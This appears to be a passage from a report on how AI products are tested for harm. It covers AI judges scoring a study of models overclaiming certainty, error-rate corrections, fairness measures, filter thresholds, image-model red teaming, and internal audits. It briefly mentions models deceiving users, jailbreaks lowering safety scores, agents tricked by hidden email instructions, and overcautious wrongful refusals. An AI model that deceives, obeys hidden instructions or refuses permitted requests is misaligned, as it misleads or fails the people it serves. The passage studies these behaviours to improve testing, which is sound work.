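In *ASSERT*, Fogliato, Palia and colleagues (2026) tried the tool on deception, which they defined roughly as claiming more certainty or support than the system had. They combined six deceptive behaviours with four situations, such as a user who starts from a false belief, and wrote five scenarios for each combination, or 120 in all. An AI model played the user in six-turn conversations with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A judge scored every conversation against ten criteria, and the defect rate was 18%.

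The researchers then varied the method. Repeating the test with new conversations gave defect rates from 13% to 18%, so differences of that size could be chance. Having another AI model play the user brought the rate below 10%, and so did telling the judge to flag only unambiguous evidence. Changing the judge had the largest effect. On the same conversations, the rate was 20% with Opus 4.7, an Anthropic model, as judge and 5% with Grok 4.3 from xAI.

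They also tested all three models with all three judges. Converted into defect rates, the results were:

| System tested | Judge: GPT-5.5 | Judge: Opus 4.7 | Judge: Grok 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 18% | 20% | 5% |
| Opus 4.7 | 36% | 3% | 1% |
| Grok 4.3 | 50% | 33% | 3% |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 each look best when they are the judge. Earlier research found that AI models favour their own writing. That may explain part of the result, but it can't explain all of it, because Grok 4.3 gave low defect rates to every system and the lowest to Opus 4.7.

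Judges that produce similar totals can still disagree about which conversations to flag. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave GPT-5.5 nearly the same defect rate, but both flagged only ten of the 36 conversations that at least one of them flagged. They were measuring somewhat different things, as Opus 4.7 more often flagged small concessions to a user who kept pushing, while GPT-5.5 more often flagged literal errors of fact.

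Using more criteria also increases the number of conversations failed by mistake, because a conversation fails if it misses any one criterion. If a judge wrongly flags 2% of acceptable conversations on each of ten criteria, and these errors are independent, it will fail about 18% of acceptable conversations.

A company that refused to release any model with a deception rate above 10% could therefore pass or block GPT-5.5 through its choice of judge. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between systems as decisive if a reasonable change of method would shift the rate by more than the gap. This is sensible, but the team must still decide which changes are reasonable.

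### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

A team that knows how often its judge errs can correct the defect rate. It needs the judge's sensitivity, which is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and its specificity, which is the share of harmless outputs that it passes. The formula is:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a judge with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.97 flags 6% of outputs, the true rate is 0.03 divided by 0.87, or about 3.4%.

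If 345 of 10,000 outputs are harmful, the judge catches about 310 of them. It also wrongly flags 3% of the 9,655 harmless outputs, or about 290. That makes about 600 flags, or 6% of all outputs. Nearly half of the flags are false alarms because there are so many more harmless outputs than harmful ones.

Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 to estimate how common a condition is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges. A team estimates the judge's sensitivity and specificity from a calibration set, a sample of outputs that both people and the judge have labelled. Because these are estimates, the corrected rate is also uncertain, and the paper gives a formula for its margin of error.

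That margin can be wide. If people had labelled 200 harmful and 200 harmless outputs in the example above, the 95% interval would run from zero to nearly 6%, even with 10,000 test outputs. Most of the uncertainty comes from the harmless examples, because a small error in the estimated specificity greatly changes the estimated number of false alarms. With 2,000 harmless examples, the interval would shrink to between 2.4% and 4.4%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then using the rest of the labelling budget on whichever kind of example narrows the interval most.

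A judge like this one can't reliably measure rare harms, because it would flag about 3% of outputs even if none were harmful. If it happened to flag only 2%, the formula would give a negative rate. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used the correction to estimate how often different peer reviewers made similar comments, set negative results to zero. In a safety test, such a zero would mean only that the judge was too inaccurate to detect the harm.

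The correction can even make an estimate worse. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) examines the case where the judge is weak and the formula's denominator gets close to zero. The denominator was 0.87 in the example above, but when Fiedler had an AI judge grade answers to biology questions, it was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for another's. Dividing by 0.09 makes any error in the numerator about eleven times as large.

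Those two figures also show that a judge can be much better at grading one model than another. Labelling is expensive, so a team may want to reuse the judge's error rates from one model for the next. In Fiedler's case study, this led to the confident but wrong conclusion that the better model was worse. An alternative correction worked better in simulations, but it generally needs human labels for every model. A company that changes the model inside a product, as Microsoft seems to have done with Cowork, should therefore check its judge again.

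All this assumes that every output has a correct label, but two clinicians could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot should have asked about a flight. Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, studied this problem with toxic online comments. The usual approach makes each rater choose yes or no, combines the answers into one label and picks the AI judge that agrees with that label most often. Out of five commercial AI models, this approach picked a judge that performed 34% worse than the one they picked after allowing for reasonable disagreement. They propose letting raters mark every answer that seems defensible. When experts disagree, the "true rate" in the formula depends on the convention used to settle their disagreements.

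### What a clean result leaves open

Sometimes a set of tests turns up no failures. If the true harm rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of n clean results in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a rate of 0.1% and 3,000 tests, that chance is about 5%. So 3,000 clean results rule out rates above about 0.1% with 95% confidence, but they don't rule out lower rates. Statisticians estimate this upper limit with the rule of three, which divides three by the number of tests.

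If testing can't rule out a harmful-output rate of 0.1%, a product used 10 million times could produce anywhere from zero to about 10,000 harmful outputs. To be confident of no more than about ten, the team would need roughly three million tests with no harmful outputs. At a 0.1% rate, someone who uses the product once a day for a year has about a 31% chance of getting at least one harmful output.

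The scoring also has to be accurate enough. A judge with a specificity of 97% would flag about 90 of 3,000 harmless outputs, so people would have to check every flag before reporting that the test found no harmful outputs. Even then, any harmful outputs that the judge missed would go undetected.

Kaur nevertheless defends clean results as evidence about common harms. For a harm that occurs in 1% of outputs, 299 clean tests meet the same 95% standard, and seven of the eight public test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large. For a harm that occurs in one in 10,000 outputs, a team needs nearly 30,000 tests, but the largest of the eight sets has 2,100. For very rare but catastrophic harms, Kaur thinks companies should stop building bigger test sets and look for other kinds of evidence.

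These numbers apply to independent tests, but many test inputs are variations on a few templates, and a product that handles one variation well will probably handle the others. Kaur applies a standard correction for this. With 25 variations on each template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between their results, 3,000 tests provide about as much information as 880 independent ones. By the rule of three, the harm rate could then be as high as 0.34%, or 34,000 harmful outputs in 10 million uses. The correction is approximate, but without it the product would look safer than the evidence warrants.

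A larger problem is that test inputs may not resemble real use. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real messages to chatbots. By two measures, the test prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real messages. Some of this difference is deliberate, since the test prompts imitate people who want to cause harm. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with.

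Tests that imitate ordinary users can also differ from real use. An AI model that writes test cases may produce too many of the situations that are easiest to generate. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge this risk in their own tool. Real users misspell words, change the subject and leave out important details. The estimate of 10,000 harmful outputs therefore holds only if the tests contain the same mix of inputs as real use. Running more tests of the same sort makes the estimate more precise but doesn't correct a mismatch with real users.

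### Comparing groups

A low defect rate can hide a group of people for whom the product works badly. Fairness tests therefore calculate the results for each group separately. Suppose a company tests a hiring tool on two groups of 1,000 applicants:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 400 | 200 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 300 | 150 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 60 | 80 |
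| True-positive rate (share of the qualified selected) | 75% | 75% |
| False-positive rate (share of the unqualified selected) | 10% | 10% |
| Selection rate (share of all applicants selected) | 36% | 23% |

The tool selects qualified people at the same rate in both groups, and it also selects unqualified people at the same rate in both. Yet a member of Group A is over one and a half times as likely to be selected as a member of Group B. Among the people selected, 83% of those from Group A are qualified, compared with 65% of those from Group B.

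Better engineering won't remove this conflict. A perfect tool would select every qualified applicant and nobody else, which means 40% of Group A and 20% of Group B. To select 36% of Group B, a tool would have to pick 360 people when only 200 are qualified. At least 160 of them would be unqualified, so the group's false-positive rate would be at least 20%, twice that of Group A.

The team therefore has to choose a measure, based partly on how far it trusts the label "qualified". If the label means that an applicant holds a licence the job legally requires, there is a good case for equal true-positive rates, which give qualified people the same chance whatever their group. If it means that an applicant resembles people the company hired in the past, equal true-positive rates could preserve an old bias, and the gap in selection rates would be worth investigating.

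Microsoft's 2022 Standard requires teams to set a maximum gap between groups, but in this example the gap is either zero or 13 percentage points, depending on the measure. A team should say which measure it will use, and why, before it sees the results, so that it can't pick whichever one makes the product look fair.

A generative system's output often can't be checked against a correct answer. In one operation that Bullwinkel and colleagues describe, testers asked an image generator for pictures of people such as a secretary and a boss without mentioning gender. They generated 50 images for each prompt and hand-labelled the gender of the people shown. With 50 images, the estimated share of women could be off by as much as 14 percentage points by chance alone. More images would reduce that error, but the team would still have to choose and defend a target, such as making half the bosses women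 or matching the share of women among real bosses.

Testing by group also needs far more data. If a team runs 3,000 tests split evenly across ten groups and finds no harm, it can only rule out harm rates above about 1% for each group, because each had just 300 tests.

### Harms that build up after release

Most of these tests score a single output or a short conversation, but emotional dependence can develop over months. The conversations in the ASSERT study lasted six turns. A chatbot might be kind and sensible in every message to a lonely user who gradually stops calling friends. A tester who plays a lonely person for an afternoon can notice that a chatbot encourages more contact, but won't become dependent on the chatbot in that time.

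Work on measuring such harms is at an early stage. In 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues were developing guidelines with experts in psychology, sociology and medicine to help testers tell acceptable behaviour from risky behaviour and connect it to possible effects on users. Microsoft has also joined a task force at MLCommons, an industry group that develops benchmarks. The task force is discussing how to define psychosocial risks and measure whether safeguards help. Records of real use can't establish on their own whether a chatbot causes these harms. If heavy users turn out to be lonelier than other people, the chatbot may have made them lonely, or lonely people may have been more likely to use it.

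Harm from misuse also depends on what happens after the system produces an output. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) points out that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, so they don't show whether a user could act on it or could have done as much with a search engine. Researchers would have to compare what people can do with and without the system to find out.

Effects on society are harder still to test for. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), a study of people who design these tests, notes that current evaluations leave gaps in knowledge of these effects. Some appear only when many people use the same product. If a chatbot gave a million students the same sensible outline for an essay, no single answer would count as a defect, but the essays might become more alike. A team could only detect this by comparing the work of many students over time,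 which it can't do before release because the students aren't using the product yet.

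## How harms are reduced and the remedy tested

When testing reveals a harm, the product team can change what the model learns, how it responds, what reaches the user, or who may use the product and for what. Most teams combine several of these mitigations, an approach engineers call defence in depth, because each one lets some harm through.

### Changing the model

Mitigation starts with the training data. Microsoft filtered the datasets for its image generators, MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2, to reduce material such as explicit violence and child sexual abuse imagery. A model trained on little of this material is less likely to produce realistic versions of it.

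Data filtering suits material that is harmful wherever it appears. It does little to prevent deepfakes, because the team has no good reason to remove ordinary photographs of politicians from a dataset. A model may also produce harmful pictures by combining things it learned separately. According to Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2 Model Card* (2026), image generators can produce harmful pictures on request even after data filtering. Gaps in the filtering are also expensive to fix, since the team may have to retrain the model.

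Developers can also train a model to refuse certain requests, or send it standing instructions with each request. These methods are better suited than filters to bad answers that contain nothing forbidden. A filter wouldn't block a Copilot Health answer that attributed calf pain to muscle strain, so developers have to train or instruct the chatbot to ask about recent travel. But jailbreaks can often defeat this training. In an MLCommons test that Stanford HAI describes, most models had a "good" or "very good" safety rating in normal use, but nearly every score dropped when the testers tried jailbreaks, in some cases by a full grade or more.

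A model can rewrite a risky prompt into a milder one instead of refusing it. *A Safety Report*, a 2026 comparison of several AI models, found that Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro tended to do this, while Seedream 4.5, from the Chinese company ByteDance, relied on blocking. When a request got past Seedream's filters, the picture was often highly toxic. On one set of risky prompts, 52% of Nano Banana Pro's results were safe, against 40% of Seedream's. The two products differ in many other ways, so these results don't prove that rewriting prompts is safer than blocking them, but they suggest that a team should look at how bad the failures are as well as how many there are.

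### Filters

A filter is usually a classifier, an AI model that scores how likely a request or an output is to be harmful. If the score passes a threshold, the system blocks it. Input filters save computation because they stop a request before the main model runs, but a coded or misspelled request can get past them. Output filters check what the model produces, so they can catch a harmful picture that came from an innocent prompt.

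Products can depend heavily on safeguards that block unsafe content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests of the company's new image models on prompts designed to break its rules. With one model, 88% of the prompts about hate led to a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked most of the rest. Of the prompts about sexual content, only 10% led to a safe picture, and the safeguards blocked 89%. Without the safeguards, the product would probably still handle most of the hate prompts safely, but not the sexual ones.

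A second filter helps most when its mistakes are unrelated to those of the first. If two filters each miss 10% of harmful requests and their mistakes are independent, only 1% get past both. If both filters miss the same coded phrases, up to 10% could get through.

### Limits on use and release

Some mitigations change what people can do with a model rather than the model itself. Cowork's email preview, for instance, lets users catch a wrong recipient, which no general filter could recognise as wrong. Narrow permissions work even when users approve actions without reading them, because an agent that can't open the payroll folder can't leak its contents, even if an attacker has manipulated the agent.

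Labels are a weaker form of interface design. OpenAI put a moving watermark on videos downloaded from its Sora 2 app, along with metadata recording where they came from. Labels suit deception because whether a video deceives depends on context. A realistic video of a flood could be part of a film or a charity scam. But a label only helps if it survives copying and viewers notice it and care.

Limits on access suit harms that mostly affect a particular group. Copilot Health is for adults only, and OpenAI applies stricter thresholds to users it believes are under 18. How well these limits work depends on how accurately the company estimates a user's age.

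A phased release suits harms that the team can't predict. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes a launch by limited invitation, and Microsoft first gave its general-purpose model MAI-Thinking-1 to a small group of customers. But the early users may be unusually careful or skilled, and a small group is unlikely to run into a rare harm.

The last option is to withhold a feature. At launch, Sora 2 couldn't generate videos of public figures from a text prompt or turn one video into another. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025) describes a similar restriction on an image generator, which would not edit realistic photographs of children. Withholding a feature suits severe harms that the other safeguards can't reliably prevent, but it denies the feature to people with good reasons to use it, such as a parent who wants to brighten a birthday photo.

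Even withholding a feature can require a classifier. OpenAI had to recognise photographs of children to refuse to edit them. On a test set of nearly 4,000 images, its classifier found 97% of the realistic pictures of children, so about 3% could have been edited. Companies may also relax such restrictions later. OpenAI had tried to stop its earlier DALL·E image generators from depicting any public figure, but it let GPT-4o depict adult public figures unless they opted out.

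### How Microsoft tested its image models

The text-to-image models MAI-Image-1 and MAI-Image-2 show how these mitigations are combined. Their developers worried most about explicit violence, nudity and child safety.

After filtering the training data, the team tested MAI-Image-1 with its external safeguards switched off. The model produced some harmful pictures when testers used toxic prompts or jailbreaks. The team can use a test like this to estimate how much harmful output the safeguards need to prevent and as a baseline for judging them, but not to determine how safe the product will be.

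The team then turned on filters for both prompts and pictures. It also used a prompt enhancer, which rewrites a user's request into a form the image model handles better. Microsoft says the enhancer also reduces risk somewhat. The team next tested the system with Microsoft's own collection of adversarial prompts. A few of the resulting pictures needed a closer look, and most of these were mild or ambiguous. The team added more detectors to cover them.

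Microsoft tested the enlarged set of filters again on a public benchmark. The filters blocked additional images, and the company describes the remaining cases as highly ambiguous. Using different prompts was useful because the team had chosen its new detectors after seeing the failures in its own collection.

A separate review of child safety then found that the model might include children even when a prompt didn't mention them, such as "people jumping on a trampoline", so a prompt filter would miss these cases. The team made the filter more sensitive to reduce how often children appeared, both overall and in worrying situations. Microsoft acknowledges that this blocked some harmless images, but judged that acceptable because the possible harm was severe.

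MAI-Image-2 started with the same safeguards. The AI Red Team attacked it in eight categories of harm, with methods ranging from plain requests to advanced attacks. The team reported each weakness to the developers, who tried to fix it. The team then attacked the updated model. Microsoft calls this a "break-fix cycle". The number of findings "decreased significantly", and most of the remaining ones took moderate to high effort to reproduce.

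Staff also checked more than 2,000 generated images by hand. The few potentially harmful ones, such as the crying child with a toy, appeared only sporadically in further testing, which Microsoft took as a sign of random variation rather than a predictable fault. It also reports that the safeguards blocked all sexualised or exploitative content involving children, and it rated the model's risk as low. Teams that put the model into other products added their own safeguards, including automated judges that check finished images.

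The sequence of steps is sensible, but Microsoft describes nearly all the results in words rather than numbers. It says "only a very small number" of the 2,000 images were potentially harmful, which could mean two (0.1%) or twenty (1%). Even if none of the 2,000 was clearly unsafe, the 95% upper limit on the true rate, by the rule of three, would be 0.15%, or 1,500 unsafe images per million. The fall in red-team findings doesn't give a failure rate either.

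Microsoft also tends to compare each model with the one before. It judged the risk of MAI-Image-2 to be consistent with that of MAI-Image-1. The *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (September 2026) again described safety as "broadly consistent with the prior model version", although the new model could also edit existing pictures. Without published rates, outsiders can't tell whether several declines in safety, each small enough to be called "broadly consistent", have added up to a large one.

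### The cost of a stricter filter

Microsoft's decision about images of children is an example of a choice that comes with every filter. Suppose a product receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 1,000 are harmful, and the team is considering two thresholds:

| | Lenient setting | Strict setting |
|---|---|---|
| Share of harmful requests caught | 90% | 97% |
| Share of harmless requests blocked | 1% | 3% |
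| Harmful requests that pass | 100 | 30 |
| Harmless requests blocked | 9,990 | 29,970 |

The strict setting stops 70 more harmful requests and blocks 19,980 more harmless ones, or about 285 for each extra harmful request it stops. Whether that is a good exchange is a value judgement that no test can settle. Most people would accept far more than 285 refusals to stop one request for sexual images of children, but hardly anyone would accept that many to stop one for a slightly gory Halloween poster.

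The tradeoff also depends on who uses the product. If 10,000 of the million requests were harmful, the strict setting would stop 700 more of them and block 19,800 more harmless ones. That is about 28 harmless requests for each harmful one, a tenth of the earlier ratio, with the same filter. A threshold that makes sense for an anonymous public website could therefore be much too strict for a school's drawing tool.

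OpenAI published a real example with its GPT-4o image generator. It tested the product first with only its prompt and output filters, and then with the chat model also able to refuse requests:

| Prompts | Unsafe results: filters only | Unsafe results: refusals added | Wrongful refusals: filters only | Wrongful refusals: refusals added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by human red-teamers | 4.5% | 2.9% | 5.9% | 14.4% |
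| Generated automatically | 3.1% | 2.5% | 10.1% | 17.0% |
| Based on real-world scenarios | 7.1% | 6.8% | 0.4% | 0.7% |

On the red-teamers' prompts, the extra safeguard removed about a third of the unsafe results that the filters had missed, but it more than doubled the wrongful refusals. On the realistic prompts, it had little effect on either. A team that looked only at the red-teamers' prompts might reject the safeguard because of the wrongful refusals, while one that looked only at the realistic prompts might see little reason to build it.

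Companies can set different filter thresholds for different kinds of harm. In OpenAI's tests of Sora 2, the filters missed 0.3% of unsafe videos about self-harm and wrongly blocked 5.4% of harmless ones. For violence and gore, they missed 4.9% and wrongly blocked 3.0%. OpenAI may have chosen to be more careful about self-harm, or unsafe videos on that subject may be easier to recognise.

Wrongful blocking also harms some people more than others. OpenAI tuned its classifier for photographs to label doubtful cases as children. About one in five of the images labelled that way did not show a realistic child, and OpenAI warns that the mistakes can include younger-looking adults. These adults could therefore lose the ability to edit their own pictures.

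A better classifier can reduce both false positives and false negatives, so a team should consider improving the classifier as well as choosing between thresholds. But improving it takes time, and the team has to set a threshold for the launch.

### Checking that the remedy works

A team tests a mitigation by measuring the defect rate before and after the change. This comparison can easily make the mitigation look more effective than it is.

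In the hypothetical test of Copilot Health, 18 of 600 answers failed. The developers notice that several of the failures concern calf pain, and they instruct the chatbot to ask about travel whenever a user mentions a sore leg. When they run the same 600 inputs again, only three answers fail. The defect rate on these inputs has fallen from 3% to 0.5%, but the developers wrote the instruction after reading those failures, and it won't help a user who mentions chest pain and leaves out a recent flight. On 600 fresh inputs, 12 answers might fail, a rate of 2%. With samples of this size, the difference between 18 failures and 12 could easily be due to chance.

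Random variation can make a useless remedy look effective. If an image generator produces a bad picture one time in ten for a certain prompt, a team that notices the bad picture, changes something irrelevant and tries the prompt again has a 90% chance of getting an acceptable result. Sporadic failures like those of MAI-Image-2 are especially likely to mislead a team that reruns only the prompts that failed.

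A fairer test uses inputs that the developers haven't seen. The team sets some inputs aside at the start, fixes the product using the rest, and then runs the old and new versions on the reserved inputs, preferably several times each. The test also includes harmless requests, because a product that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect safety score. If the team keeps adjusting the product until it passes, they have started tuning it to the reserved inputs too and need a new set.

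Published results don't always make clear whether the prompts used to tune a safeguard were kept out of its evaluation. OpenAI used what it learned from red teaming to tune Sora 2's prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds. It also built the safety evaluation from thousands of prompts collected through red teaming, and it doesn't report whether these included prompts used for tuning. If they did, the published figures may understate how much the filters miss in ordinary use.

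For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI ran the same adversarial prompts through the two new models and the previous version. Unsafe pictures got past the safeguards for 1.64% of prompts with the old version, and for 1.09% and 1.41% with the new models. The company notes that neither fall was statistically significant. A team that used a separate sample of prompts for each version would need about 7,000 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 1.64% to 1.09%. Running both versions on the same prompts, as OpenAI did, can reduce that number.

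The smaller categories need even more caution. For extremism, the rate fell from 2.56% to zero with both new models, but the published percentages would fit a set of only 39 prompts, in which case the entire improvement was one picture. OpenAI also warns that its findings apply to a fixed set of prompts and to the safeguards as tested. Readers can still check all of this because OpenAI published the rates, which isn't possible with Microsoft's descriptions.

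### When one improvement harms another

A remedy can reduce the harm it targets but make something else worse. Stanford HAI's 2026 AI Index concludes from three studies that training techniques aimed at one goal of responsible AI, such as privacy, "consistently degraded others", such as fairness.

*Quantifying the Trade-Offs Between Dimensions of Trustworthy AI* (Kemmerzell and Schreiner, 2024) is the most direct test. They trained image classifiers on four sets of face images, tried to improve one quality at a time, and measured the effect on the others. One technique, differential privacy, adds noise during training to prevent anyone from working out whether a particular person's data was in the set. It improved privacy on all four sets but made the models less fair, harder to explain and less accurate, in some configurations by as much as 33 percentage points.

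Training for fairness made the models fairer only on the dataset with the greatest demographic imbalance, and it made them harder to explain and less robust on all four datasets. Training on more varied versions of the images had the mildest side effects. It made the models more robust, more accurate and easier to explain, with only minor losses of privacy and fairness.

Privacy conflicts with fairness because noise that hides one person's data also hides patterns that appear in only a few people's data. A pattern shared by 10,000 faces will survive the noise, but one shared by 50 may not, so the model gets worse at recognising small groups. Cresswell (2025), in *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions*, reviews conflicts between every pair of five such goals and warns that differential privacy can amplify biases in the data.

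Wasif and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern when several institutions trained a shared model without exchanging their raw data. In a test on brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, a model with stronger privacy protection was 14.8 percentage points less accurate. Hospitals that had less data fared worse, with a 21.4% increase in missed diagnoses. Two other methods, which used encryption instead of noise, kept fairness more stable but needed two to three times as much computing power. A company that can pay for the extra computing can therefore avoid some of the loss of fairness.

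The third study, by Cecchini and colleagues (2024), is weaker evidence. They scored 11 language models and found that GPT-4 was the most accurate and the most robust, while the much smaller Llama 2 7B was best at avoiding toxic output. But they compared models from different companies and didn't change one quality of a model to see what happened to another, so their results can't show that making GPT-4 less toxic would also make it less accurate.

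"Consistently" is therefore a little strong, especially since more varied training images improved three qualities at once. Stanford HAI also acknowledges that the studies cover specific tasks rather than general-purpose products. They still give a team good reason to repeat all its main tests after a change, including those the product has already passed. For example, when Copilot Health asks more follow-up questions, it may give safer advice about a sore calf, but it also collects more information about the user's health and travels, which a privacy reviewer would want to examine again.

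## Three views of what the teams achieve

A responsible-AI team can define a harm well, measure it carefully and test its remedy on new inputs, but it prevents nothing if the company ignores the result. People who study these teams disagree about how often the work makes a difference. The prevention view is that insiders stop harm that nobody outside the company could stop. The symbolic view is that the teams mostly make their employers look careful. The conditional view is that the same team could prevent harm or merely improve the company's image, depending on the team's power and on what the company stands to lose.

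### The prevention view

In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) make a detailed case for companies checking their own AI. Most of them worked at Google, and Raji was a fellow at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose partners include Google. Outsiders had already exposed serious faults in AI products. One external audit found that commercial face-analysis systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. But outsiders usually test a product after its launch, when it may already have hurt people. They can send it inputs and look at the outputs, but they can't see the training data or earlier versions of the model, which the company keeps as trade secrets.

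An employee can examine the data before anyone trains a model on it, ask the engineers why they chose it, and raise a problem while the product is still a plan. Changing the plan may take one meeting, while changing a finished product may mean retraining the model and explaining the delay to customers. An employee can also recommend dropping the idea before there is anything for an outsider to test.

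Raji and colleagues propose a five-stage internal audit. They illustrate it with an invented consultancy that has two clients. One wants a photo booth that takes a picture when the customer smiles, and the other wants a tool that screens for child abuse.

1. **Scoping:** The auditors ask what the product is for, whom it could affect and whether it fits the company's principles.
2. **Mapping:** They find out who is building each part, interview the engineers and list the ways the product could fail. The photo booth might not work for some autistic people, or for people from cultures with different norms about smiling. A false alarm from the abuse tool could break up a family, and a missed case could leave a child dead.
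3. **Artifact collection:** They gather the documents that describe the data and the model, and may make the product team write any that are missing. The photo booth's documents show that 78% of the faces in its dataset belong to people aged 45 or under.
4. **Testing:** They try to make the product fail, starting with the most serious risks on their list. They then rate each risk by its likelihood and severity.
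5. **Reflection:** They compare the results with the company's principles and agree on a plan with the engineers. The photo booth could go ahead once the engineers had trained it on more varied faces and left the smile trigger off by default. The company might delay the abuse tool or cancel it.

Raji and colleagues would have a dedicated audit team lead impact assessments and testing. Microsoft's reviews now include many of the steps they propose, but its product teams write their own impact assessments and often test their own products.

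Another reason to work from the inside, according to Microsoft, is that engineers can reuse what they learn from a review. The company has trained thousands of engineers and product managers in subjects such as defending agents against hidden instructions. Its RAMPART tool turns a red team's findings into tests that engineers can repeat as the system changes. An outside researcher who tricks an agent with a malicious email may get that one fault repaired, but a repeatable test lets the company check every later version for it. Microsoft also wants to limit which tools agents can use and monitor what they do while they are running, which outside critics can recommend but can't do themselves.

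Insiders therefore have better opportunities to prevent harm, but they may not use them. Raji and colleagues admit that internal auditors share an interest with the company they are auditing, and they warn that audits could become "simply acts of reputation management". Even without overt pressure, an auditor who will need the same manager's help again next month might rate a risk as medium instead of high, and nobody outside the company would know. The proposal also doesn't specify which products should be audited or how good a result must be to pass, and a company could use either decision to protect a favourite product. The paper explains how an audit could work, but both of its cases are invented, so it doesn't test whether audits are effective.

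Defenders can reply that internal checks have helped in other industries, where auditors also work for the companies they examine. Raji and colleagues point to commercial aviation, which has about one accident per two million flights. US law requires medical device makers to document how they identified and reduced risks during design. Internal auditors in finance typically have free access to records and staff.

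But these industries also have regulators, and Raji and colleagues acknowledge that internal audits are only one part of a wider system of checks. Even that system didn't prevent the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. The comparison therefore gives much less support to internal audits alone than to internal audits backed by outside enforcement.

Prevention is also hard to prove, because it requires knowing what would have happened if the team had not existed or had not intervened. If reviewers ask for a safer default setting that the engineers had already planned, the review prevented nothing. If the company cancels the child-abuse tool, nobody can count the families it would have separated.

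Prevented harms can still leave records, such as the versions of a design from before and after a review. Raji and colleagues want companies to keep a design history file, from which a reader could reconstruct the important decisions. If a company gave sceptics access to this file, they could learn a lot from it.

### The symbolic view

Symbolic compliance means adopting roles, forms and reviews that look like control without changing what the company does. People can suspect responsible-AI teams of this and still think the staff are sincere, because sincere people can spend years improving a procedure that has little effect on the products.

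Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019), in *Owning Ethics*, describe how this could happen. They combined fieldwork with interviews of 17 people, most of whom had some formal responsibility for ethics at a large technology company. They call such staff "ethics owners", because in corporate jargon the person responsible for a task "owns" it. They argue that ethics owners have to work within three beliefs that helped cause the industry's ethical problems:

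- **Meritocracy:** People in technology succeeded because they are talented, so they are the best judges of what their products might do. An engineer may therefore dismiss a possible harm as unrealistic while knowing little about the people it would affect.
- **Technological solutionism:** Social problems have technical solutions. Ethics then becomes a checklist or a piece of software, which a team can finish.
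- **Market fundamentalism:** The market rewards the best products. Ethics is then acceptable as long as it doesn't cost much.

Metcalf and colleagues fear that ethics could become "a performance of procedure". Suppose a company is building software that predicts which tenants will fall behind on their rent. The engineers decide which harms are realistic, run a standard test for bias and add a warning to the manual. All of this takes real work, but nobody asks whether landlords should have such a tool at all, because the answer might end the project.

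They also worry that risk procedures can make danger seem normal. They draw on sociologist Diane Vaughan's study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986. NASA engineers and managers had followed their procedures and repeatedly accepted signs of trouble as tolerable. A company that judges each AI model mainly against the previous one, as Microsoft tends to do with its image generators, could make a similar mistake.

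Companies can copy such mistakes from each other. They see each other's scandals and public promises, but they rarely see how another company avoided a problem, so they may all prepare for a repeat of the last scandal and overlook the same everyday harms.

*Owning Ethics* is better evidence of the pressures on these staff than of their results. The researchers didn't compare products before and after reviews, and in 2019 they thought it was too early to know whether the new roles would make companies more ethical.

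Employment law offers a longer record. Edelman (2016), in *Working Law*, studied how American companies responded to the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which banned discrimination at work without defining it precisely. She argued that the companies came to influence what the law meant in practice, through roughly these steps:

1. Lawyers and personnel managers interpreted the vague law for their employers, often as a risk of lawsuits.
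2. Companies wrote anti-discrimination policies, appointed diversity officers and set up complaint procedures. Other companies copied them.
3. Employees took their complaints to these internal procedures, where people who worked for the company decided what counted as discrimination.
4. Companies used the procedures to resist lawsuits, and people came to see them as a sign of fairness.
5. Judges began to mention the procedures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant evidence, and eventually accepted their existence as enough.

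Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the organisations a law is supposed to control help determine its content. A company could have an excellent policy that it never enforced, or a diversity officer with no power, and still impress a court.

In *When organizations rule* (2011), Edelman, Krieger and colleagues tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges became more likely to infer from a company's procedures that it hadn't discriminated. They were most likely to do so when the employee had little power, or when they had to rule on something about the company that they couldn't observe. The second finding is especially relevant to AI because an outsider can't observe how a chatbot behaves in millions of private conversations, but can easily see that the company has a review board.

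*When "Best Practices" Win, Employees Lose* analysed court opinions from the first 35 years after the Act. Employers did much better in cases where judges relied on company procedures without examining them. The procedures may not have caused all of this advantage, since a judge who already favours the employer may cite them as a convenient reason. Court opinions also can't show how much discrimination the procedures prevented. But the two studies do show that intelligent, independent people can mistake a procedure for a result, even when their job is to tell them apart.

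In *Privacy Law's False Promise*, Waldman (2020) found the same pattern developing in privacy, a field closer to responsible AI. Waldman interviewed engineers, lawyers and privacy staff and attended industry conferences. A privacy impact assessment is supposed to identify dangers to the people whose data a company collects, but Waldman found that companies could treat it as protection for themselves, a document to produce if they were sued. One executive described keeping records of everything for that purpose, and 11 of 13 compliance staff agreed.

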